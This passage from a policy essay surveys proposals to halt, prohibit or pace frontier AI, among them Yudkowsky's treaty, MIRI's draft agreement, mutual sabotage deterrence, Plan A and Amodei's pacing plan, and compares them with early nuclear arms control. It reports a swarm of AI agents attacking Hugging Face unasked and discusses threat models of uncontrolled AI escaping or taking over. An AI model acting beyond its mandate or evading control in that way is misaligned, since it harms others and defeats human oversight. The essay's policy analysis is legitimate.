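Yudkowsky thought the letter's demands were far too modest, and said so in *Time* on 29 March. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the models of 2023, he wrote, and making a superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but he expected the first serious failure with superintelligence to kill everyone. He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments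 or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the limit over the years as training methods became more efficient.

He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He was not asking anyone to attack at once. But a treaty normally binds only the countries that join it, and his plan would let members bomb a country that had never signed.

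A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing, and members of the community argued over it for weeks. Yudkowsky's defenders thought he had only spelled out what a ban with real enforcement means. They pointed out that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without starting a general war. His critics answered that Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and that bombing Chinese data centres would risk a nuclear war. Much of the disagreement was about how likely AI is to cause extinction. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain on the present course, so some extra risk of nuclear war looks acceptable to him. Someone who puts the danger at 5 or even 20 per cent can share his fear of AI and still find the plan reckless.

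On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to create modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement committed no state to anything, which is probably why so many people could agree on it.

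That November, advocates of a halt put their demands into a draft treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and remarks that hardly anyone had yet written a concrete proposal.

### The call for a prohibition

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, whoever built it. If they are right, no country can gain by building it first, and the usual argument for hurrying, that a rival will get there first, no longer holds.

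On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released another public statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures.

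The signatories disagreed about what the statement demanded. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*. The wording allows both readings, because the prohibition would end once its two conditions were met, but they might never be met. The main difference from the 2023 letter is that the statement sets no time limit, so developers would have to show that it was safe to continue.

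The statement did not name a law, an agency or a penalty. A superintelligence would be just as dangerous wherever someone built it, so at least the United States and China would have to agree to a prohibition.

### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team supplied the missing details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states would join, some under pressure of sanctions. The coalition would postpone superintelligence until alignment researchers had years of success behind them, which the four think might take decades.

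Under the proposal, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and anyone using more than 10²² to train one would need permission and supervision. People could keep using existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train.

Governments could not enforce the limit without knowing where the chips are. They would have to find the world's existing AI chips, using customer records, electricity consumption and their intelligence services, and track every new one from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, including those owned by American and Chinese companies.

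States would also have to ban some research. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and so escape the prohibition. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather stop the research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise governments would one day have to monitor ordinary home computers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

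The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or stayed outside. It could then escalate to "other means" of disrupting a project, a phrase that could cover sabotage or force. This might work against a small state. But if the United States or China openly decided to leave, the other could do little to stop it without risking a war between nuclear powers.

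Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt financial markets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept this because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, a risk that no other industry would tolerate. The figure is a judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

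One objection to their proposal is that tracking AI chips and questioning researchers would help tyrants. They answer that if a company succeeded in controlling a superintelligence, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power, which would be worse. That is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time before it protected them from anything.

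The other objection is that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Anthropic has made automating this research a main aim of its alignment team. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, while a stronger one may already be out of control. They disagree with Amodei about when to slow down, because he thinks researchers can learn about alignment only from capable models, which they think may be too dangerous to have. They also warn that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of other models.

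They concede that no government is yet willing to sign, so they propose a staged version that would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Eight months before MIRI's draft appeared, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) dismissed a moratorium as unworkable in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. The three Americans share much of MIRI's fear. They think a loss of control is likely if anyone lets AI systems do AI research at full speed without people in charge. But they argue that armies want the same abilities that would trigger a pause, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless" because each side would go on in secret for fear that the other was doing so.

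In place of a treaty they propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose one state makes a rush for superintelligence. It may lose control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals.
2. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.
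3. They can do so fairly easily, because training takes months in huge data centres that nobody can hide or protect from missiles and that hackers can often reach.
4. A state that understands this will expect rivals to wreck its project, and will not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures. It starts with spying, then moves to covert tampering, such as corrupting training data, and then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Physical attacks, which they think are probably unnecessary, come near the top, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. They believe the great powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they advise governments to make the ladder known in advance, prepare the cyberattacks, and put large data centres far from cities.

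A treaty would set one limit for everyone and let inspectors judge who had crossed it. Mutual sabotage requires no agreement, and each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. This is quicker to establish but more likely to start a war by mistake. A government could misread a commercial training run as a bid for dominance, or blame an accidental breakdown on an enemy. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and hope that states will open their data centres to inspection to avoid being sabotaged wrongly. Their plan would then begin to resemble a treaty, except that states would accept inspections because they already faced the threat of sabotage.

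The plan also requires states to attack first, since sabotage would come too late once a rival had succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, although in public he proposed ultimatums. They present this as a warning of how far leaders might go if they feared a rival's sudden rise. Still, their own plan works only if leaders are willing to take the less extreme step of sabotaging a rival first.

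### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more optimistic scheme, *AI 2040*. The group was already well known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which uncontrolled progress ends very badly. *AI 2040* sets out, as a year-by-year story, what the group thinks governments should do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by one of the story's contributors, concedes that its American government makes only good decisions. The other countries behave as they normally would and cheat when it benefits them.

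In the story, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5 per cent of the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side may audit. They cap how capable AI may become and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems that match the best human experts, and keep these systems locked in guarded buildings while they work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement.

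MIRI's draft would stop progress almost at once, but the AI Futures Project thinks going too slowly is also dangerous. Arms control agreements often collapse after a decade or two. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might use them to build something dangerous in a little over ten years, and eventually anyone could train a powerful AI on ordinary equipment. The group also promises enormous growth to people who dislike slowing down. In the story, a yearly payment to each citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

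Like MIRI's draft, the plan would need each state to admit its main rival's inspectors to its most valuable plants. Around 2040, once everyone is very sure the AI systems are aligned, governments would also give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people kept control of ordinary policy. This would surrender more power than anything in the American proposals of 1946.

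Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and Semafor reported that people who want faster AI had already attacked the plan. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic essay in Planned Obsolescence, describes it as basically an arms control deal. The plan's most doubtful step is technical. For about a decade, guards and monitoring systems would have to contain very large numbers of AI systems as clever as the cleverest people, without anyone knowing for certain what goals those AIs had.

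### Slower without stopping

Most people who run AI companies, and many safety researchers, want something milder. Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September 2026, two months after the appeal by AI developers and company leaders for help in pacing AI research. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind since 2023. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next AI, so progress had sped up drastically that summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one was hurt, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

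His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government help to do this, because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

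Amodei says that pacing AI does not mean halting it. In the November essay he calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that it will do great good, and that careful companies can build it safely. He asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and a wider effort to pace the most advanced systems.

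Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk welcomed the September essay. Karpf, a critic of the industry, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but does not think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing everyone down. A rule that kept companies in their current positions would suit the leader, but that is no argument against outside evaluators, whom Anthropic also has to let in. Mowshowitz (2026), a member of the AI safety community, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

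Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure progress. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, a score for how badly a language model predicts text during the first stage of training. Under his proposal, companies would agree on a series of levels and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, welcomes the idea with reservations and publishes the company's own figures. The loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code or solve scientific problems, so a company could make its model much more capable without reaching the next level.

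Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that better methods have lately done more than bigger computers to improve AI. This supports MIRI's view that a limit on operations alone would soon fail. It also makes the limit harder to defend politically, since even its supporters dislike the ban on research that MIRI wants to add.

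The table compares what the main proposals would mean for governments.

| Proposal | What states would have to do | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Impose a moratorium if companies will not stop themselves | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Close large chip clusters, their own included, and bomb any that others build in defiance | Indefinitely |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a priority | Not stated |
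| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | Prepare to sabotage rivals, and expect the same | Until states find a safer arrangement |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit it, by means not stated | Until scientists and the public agree |
| MIRI's draft, November 2025 | Admit inspectors, track chips, ban some research, and act against outsiders | Perhaps decades |
| Plan A, July 2026 | Regulate AI jointly with a rival, then give AI the last word on some uses of force | Until about 2040 |
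| Amodei, September 2026 | Require outside evaluators, permit companies to agree on limits, and negotiate abroad | Not stated |

Yudkowsky made the most extreme demand a week after the pause letter, and no later plan has publicly gone as far. After 2023, proposals for a halt gained many more supporters and became much more detailed. A milder demand for slower progress also spread among the AI companies after AI began to speed up its own development.

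### The response by December 2026

Surveys suggest that the public favours caution. In a comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), Greg Colbourn quoted a survey in which 64 per cent of people thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it had been proved safe, and only 5 per cent supported the present fast, unregulated development. It is easy to tell an interviewer that a dangerous thing should wait until it is safe, so these figures are poor evidence that people would accept inspectors, research bans or a conflict with China.

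By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Congress had not reached a consensus, and President Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, thought there was almost no chance of a law before the November elections.

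On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left of American politics, proposed to ban superintelligence. Their bill would make the ban permanent and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The 2025 signatories had asked only for a prohibition that could be lifted. The bill is the closest a halt has come to becoming American law, but a ban in one country would not achieve what its supporters in the AI safety community want. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

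The White House preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei sees steps in it similar to his own proposal for resident evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The administration also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures do not limit how capable AI may become. They match what the moderate part of the community had asked for, except that no law requires them.

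On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence of the danger, they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders.

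## Which lessons of the atomic scientists carry over to AI?

People who want to halt AI and people who think a halt is absurd both cite the atomic scientists. Whether the history helps either side depends on how closely AI resembles the bomb. A difference between AI and the bomb can make drastic measures more necessary and also make governments less likely to accept them.

### How AI differs from the bomb

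Governments owned the early atomic plants, so a treaty on the bomb needed the consent of a few governments that already ran their own programmes. Companies do most of the work on AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Much more money is also at stake. In 1946 the economic value of atomic energy was unclear, whereas businesses everywhere already use AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion in today's money, while investment in AI data centres now exceeds $400 billion.

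A government that wanted to halt AI would have to overrule a large industry at home as well as negotiate abroad. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a network of political funds, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, that supports candidates friendly to AI and opposes others. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. In 1946 the mining companies, a much weaker lobby, made Baruch drop the proposal for international ownership of uranium mines.

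AI is also harder to check. Advanced chips are a little like uranium, because few countries can supply them, and Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But once a company has released a model, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards. Gibbons quotes an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, according to which the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of so powerful a tool. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments cannot contain the technology and should concentrate on how states and companies behave. Someone who expects a released model to be catastrophic could conclude instead that governments must act before anyone trains it.

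Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) uses the 1963 test ban talks to explain why checking compliance is a political problem as well as a technical one. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than results from seismology. Daley then imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. Inspectors would need to see enough to trust the declarations, but what they saw might also expose secrets and weak points. Better tools for analysing the records of these runs would catch more cheating and reveal more secrets, so technical progress could give the inspected country a new reason to refuse inspections.

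Many people doubt that superintelligence is possible, whereas after Hiroshima nobody doubted that the bomb worked. In September 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replied that nobody knows how to make such a machine, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He also dismissed the idea that AI will design its own successors as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. That dismissal has become hard to defend now that AI does much of the work of building the next AI, though it could do so without ever reaching superintelligence. As long as respected people deny the danger, governments can easily justify refusing drastic demands.

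Two other differences make such a demand more reasonable. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more ability stops being useful. Countries with enough bombs could accept limits at little risk, but a country ahead in AI might expect to keep benefiting from its lead. Daley thinks such a country would also have no reason to warn its rivals about what it was doing. Both differences would make the AI race more dangerous and harder to stop by agreement.

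The other difference is that a superintelligence might be impossible to control, whereas bombs do nothing until somebody fires them. Fear of retaliation restrains the governments that hold the bombs, so deterrence could do much of what a world authority was meant to do. Deterrence is the main reason why the atomic scientists' worst fears did not come true, but it would not restrain a superintelligence that had escaped its owners. A threat might still persuade a government not to build one.

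| | Atomic weapons in the 1940s | AI in 2026 | Effect on the case for drastic demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Governments | Mostly companies | Harder to win |
| Economic value | Unclear | Very large | Harder to win |
| Checking | Plants are hard to hide | Data centres are visible, copied software is not | Harder to win, but a reason to act early |
| Proof of the danger | Two destroyed cities | Theory and minor incidents | Harder to win |
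| Value of a bigger lead | Small beyond a certain point | No obvious limit | More necessary and harder to win |
| Control by the owner | Weapons follow orders | Uncertain for advanced systems | More necessary |

Zaidi and Dafoe also listed some advantages of the present. In 2021 they thought the great powers were less bitterly opposed than in 1946 and knew much more about one another. That advantage looks smaller now. *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) describes growing competition between great powers and the breakdown of the usual methods of arms control.

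### Why the builders carry on

The two cases are very alike in at least one respect, the makers' reasons for continuing. Tallarita looked for the atomic scientists' reasons in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, wrote that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But Germany might be building one, and they saw no reply except a counter-threat with the same weapon. James Chadwick concluded in 1941 that some country was bound to make the bomb. He began taking sleeping pills and was still taking them 28 years later. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

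Others could not quite believe in the danger. Frederick Soddy, a pioneer of radioactivity, told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he did not expect it to happen. Tallarita similarly admits that he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 and that the worry has not changed any important decision in his life. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will very probably build it.

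His examples support the conclusion less firmly than he thinks. The fear of a German bomb was mistaken, since Germany never reached industrial production. The bomb may have been inevitable in the long run, but a handful of people had a large effect on when it came. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led to the British calculations that later persuaded the Americans. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility.

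The fear of a rival has a better basis in AI than it had for the atomic scientists, because even MIRI's treaty researchers estimate that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind. A worried engineer who resigns changes little if someone else takes the job. That is a reason to ask governments for rules that bind everyone, and it explains why people who first appeal to the builders' consciences often end up asking for a treaty.

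### Radical plans and shallow support

Zaidi and Dafoe's most encouraging lesson for people with drastic proposals is that a proposal that normally looks extreme can become official policy in the right circumstances. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States had offered to hand its atomic plants to an international authority. They credit the shock of the bomb and the war, and the new international institutions that governments were already founding.

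Few of these conditions hold for AI. Fear has grown, and a bill to ban superintelligence is before Congress, but there has been no comparable shock. Institutions are weakening. Williams reports that in spring 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed to agree for the third time in a row. AI experts also disagree about the danger far more than physicists did about the bomb. A serious accident could change some of this quickly. Lilienthal's board had about seven weeks to write its plan, and the plan relied on a method for making nuclear fuel safe that hardly worked. Campaigners who want a treaty after an accident therefore have good reason to work out the technical details now, as MIRI has tried to do.

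The discouraging lesson is that official support may not last. Many of the powerful Americans who backed international control were what Zaidi and Dafoe call realists, people who put national power first. They backed it because the public liked it or because they thought the terms protected American security, and they dropped it as soon as it became awkward. Supporters of AI safety have already seen something similar. The heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept building AI, and the promises they made to the White House in September 2026 are voluntary.

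Even so, campaigners need such people. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report got as far as it did partly because the men behind it represented different interests. Byrnes had earlier tried to set atomic policy without some powerful members of Congress, and they undermined him. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for officials who are close to retirement, as Stimson was when he proposed his covenant with the Soviet Union. Such officials are freer to be idealistic, but they will not be in office to defend what they started.

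### Do warnings speed up the race?

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the AI safety community caused the race it fears, because its insistence that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful inspired others to build it. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might speed up the research. By his account, both thought it quite possible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this.

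He expects the same to happen with governments. If campaigners convince Washington that AI will decide the future, Washington will pay for military versions, as it has with other powerful technologies.

The closest parallel comes from 1939, when Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt about a possible German bomb and so helped to start the American bomb project. The evidence that scientists' warnings sped up the arms race after 1945 is weaker. Boyer argued that the warnings made it easier for officials to win support for more bombs. But the Soviet Union sped up its project because the United States had used the bomb, not because of scientists' magazine articles, and Truman's hydrogen bomb decision followed the Soviet test and intense lobbying by the weapon's supporters.

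Events since Landau-Taylor wrote have only partly supported him. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes, and in January 2026 the Defense Department published a strategy to put AI first. But companies still run the leading projects, and the White House responded to their warnings in 2026 with safety promises and a hotline to China. Landau-Taylor has a good case about how DeepMind and OpenAI began, but since ChatGPT's success in 2022, investors have had plenty of commercial reasons to fund AI without believing in superintelligence.

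In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) makes the related complaint that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable so that they can present themselves as the only people able to make it safe. This is a reason to distrust a company that says it deserves special treatment because it is careful, but it hardly applies to people who want the companies to stop or to accept outside evaluators.

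### What a failed prediction costs

The atomic scientists are poor evidence that experts who confidently predict catastrophe lose their credibility when it does not come. People often draw that conclusion from forecasts like the one C. P. Snow gave scientists in 1960, that without an agreement some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. But the atomic scientists lost most of their influence by 1950, before their predictions of war had had time to fail, and their correct prediction of an early Soviet bomb did not restore it.

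It is still sensible not to name a date, and the leading figures in AI safety have partly learned this lesson. In *The Problem*, an introduction to their position, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) do not name a year for the arrival of AI more capable than any human. They would be uncomfortable ruling it out within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They are much surer about what would follow, and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Landau-Taylor thinks that the leaders of such movements usually avoid naming a date, while many of their followers expect the event soon. The apostles wrote that nobody could know the date of Christ's return, but many of their followers expected to see it themselves.

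A loose date protects forecasters from being proved wrong, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check for years. Probabilities are also hard to check. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years, and also as saying he thinks the risk is more than 50 per cent. If nothing happened for 20 years, the first estimate would still look reasonable. Campaigners can do better by naming smaller events they expect along the way, as the atomic scientists did with the Soviet test, so that others can judge their forecasts before it is too late.

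Researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation argue in *Today's AI Threat* that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The case for an ultimatum in the 1940s suffered from the same kind of thinking.

### Small demands and large ones

The atomic scientists won civilian control of atomic energy at home, and later campaigners helped to win a partial test ban, but nobody achieved world government. Many people now advise the AI safety community to ask for small things. Klyman and Piliero recommend agreements about behaviour, like the 1972 agreement requiring American and Soviet ships to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly notify each other of AI accidents or large training runs. The United States also shared with the Soviet Union a kind of electronic lock that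 prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Klyman and Piliero think rivals could share AI safety methods in the same way.

The Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists founded, now gives similar advice, which fits the atomic scientists' own record. In February 2026 it held a meeting of more than 60 specialists with the Future of Life Institute, and its report recommends building norms gradually instead of assuming that governments can easily create an AI version of the nuclear treaties. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than an international framework.

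But small agreements are not permanent either. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has expired. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that arms control agreements built over decades have collapsed. Williams thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the taboo on using nuclear weapons remain intact, but says states have almost never given up weapons they still valued. If that is right, small agreements succeed largely because they leave alone what states value most.

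Nuclear arsenals grew enormously under the early treaties, but this was tolerable because a large arsenal does no harm while nobody fires it. Whether similar agreements would be enough for AI depends on the danger. Notices, audits and shared safety methods could do a great deal against accidents, theft and criminal use, but they would do little if the next large training run might produce something that nobody could control.

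### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

People in AI safety often disagree about whether those who demand a worldwide halt help or harm those who want audits. Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its "radical flank". It might make the moderates look reasonable by contrast or make the whole movement look mad.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group whose aims and methods varied, then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same. In the experiment on climate activism, support for the moderate group averaged 73 points when the other group used radical methods such as destroying property, and 69 when it did not. The difference is small, but it went the same way in the experiment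 on animal rights.

In the animal rights experiment, radical methods raised support for the moderates, but a radical aim, ending all use of animals for food, did not do so significantly. The radical aim also reduced support for the group that held it from 4.5 to 2.5, a larger drop than radical methods caused (3.9 to 3.0). People who want to halt AI mostly have radical aims and ordinary methods, such as books, petitions and draft treaties. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that Yudkowsky increases support for more moderate figures such as Amodei.

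Other studies of climate and environmental protest are mixed:

- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran experiments in Britain and the United States. In the British one, violent radicals raised support for the moderates. In the American one the moderates gained nothing clear and the radicals lost support.
- Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes surveys of the same people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway. Support for a moderate organisation rose with awareness of the protest, though there were also signs of polarisation.
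- Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports an experiment in which extreme protests lowered support for the protesters but increased concern about the climate.
- Dasch and colleagues cite evidence of harm from outside the laboratory. Green parties lost votes where activists had sabotaged something nearby, and a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the movement against spending cuts.

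Most of these studies measured what people said shortly after reading about a protest. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour contrast, because participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other. They also note that opponents may deliberately tie the moderates to the radicals, as the world federalists' opponents did in Maryland. *They’re going too far*, a pre-registered experiment (the researchers fixed their plan in advance) with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by actively distancing themselves from radicals. Doing so means quarrelling openly within the movement, as the atomic scientists did over the May-Johnson Bill.

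### Russell's ultimatum and a treaty enforced by force

Critics of Yudkowsky's 2023 article sometimes compare it with Russell's ultimatum. Both men wanted governments to be willing to use force against a country that refused international control, and both thought that this willingness would probably make force unnecessary. The proposals differ in who consents, who decides and who would suffer.

Russell wanted to obtain Soviet consent by threatening war. The Western powers would have written the terms and would have been the only side with bombs while the Soviet Union considered them. Yudkowsky's treaty would also bind the countries that enforced it, which would have to close their own large computing clusters first. Countries that signed would have agreed in advance to the penalty for breaking it, but for a country that never signed, the treaty would be an ultimatum.

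Russell's plan would have left the decision to attack to Washington. The members of a treaty could instead decide together from inspectors' reports, which should prevent some mistakes. But the evidence would often be incomplete, as Daley's example shows, and someone would still have to choose how much doubt was acceptable before bombing a building. The great powers could block action against themselves if they kept a veto, but they might refuse to join without one, a problem Baruch and Gromyko also quarrelled over.

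Russell's war would have hit Soviet cities and probably Western Europe. An air strike on a data centre might kill only the people working there, but several countries could now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1948. The treaty would also have to last for decades. If, for illustration, its members carried out ten strikes in that time and each had a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war would be about 18 per cent. Most of the people at risk would live in countries that had no part in the decision.

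Much depends on whether the great powers believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. If American and Chinese leaders believed this, neither would have a reason to cheat, and they would need force only against smaller states. If one of them thought superintelligence would bring victory, the other would have to threaten force to stop it. The treaty would most need a believable threat in that case, but threats against a nuclear power are the least believable.

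### Asking for what would work

Advocates of a halt reply that policy demands should match the danger. Bensinger and colleagues write that governments can avert catastrophe with "a sufficiently aggressive policy response", and they see no point in a weaker one. On this view, experts who believe that extinction is likely but ask only for audits give politicians a false idea of the risk.

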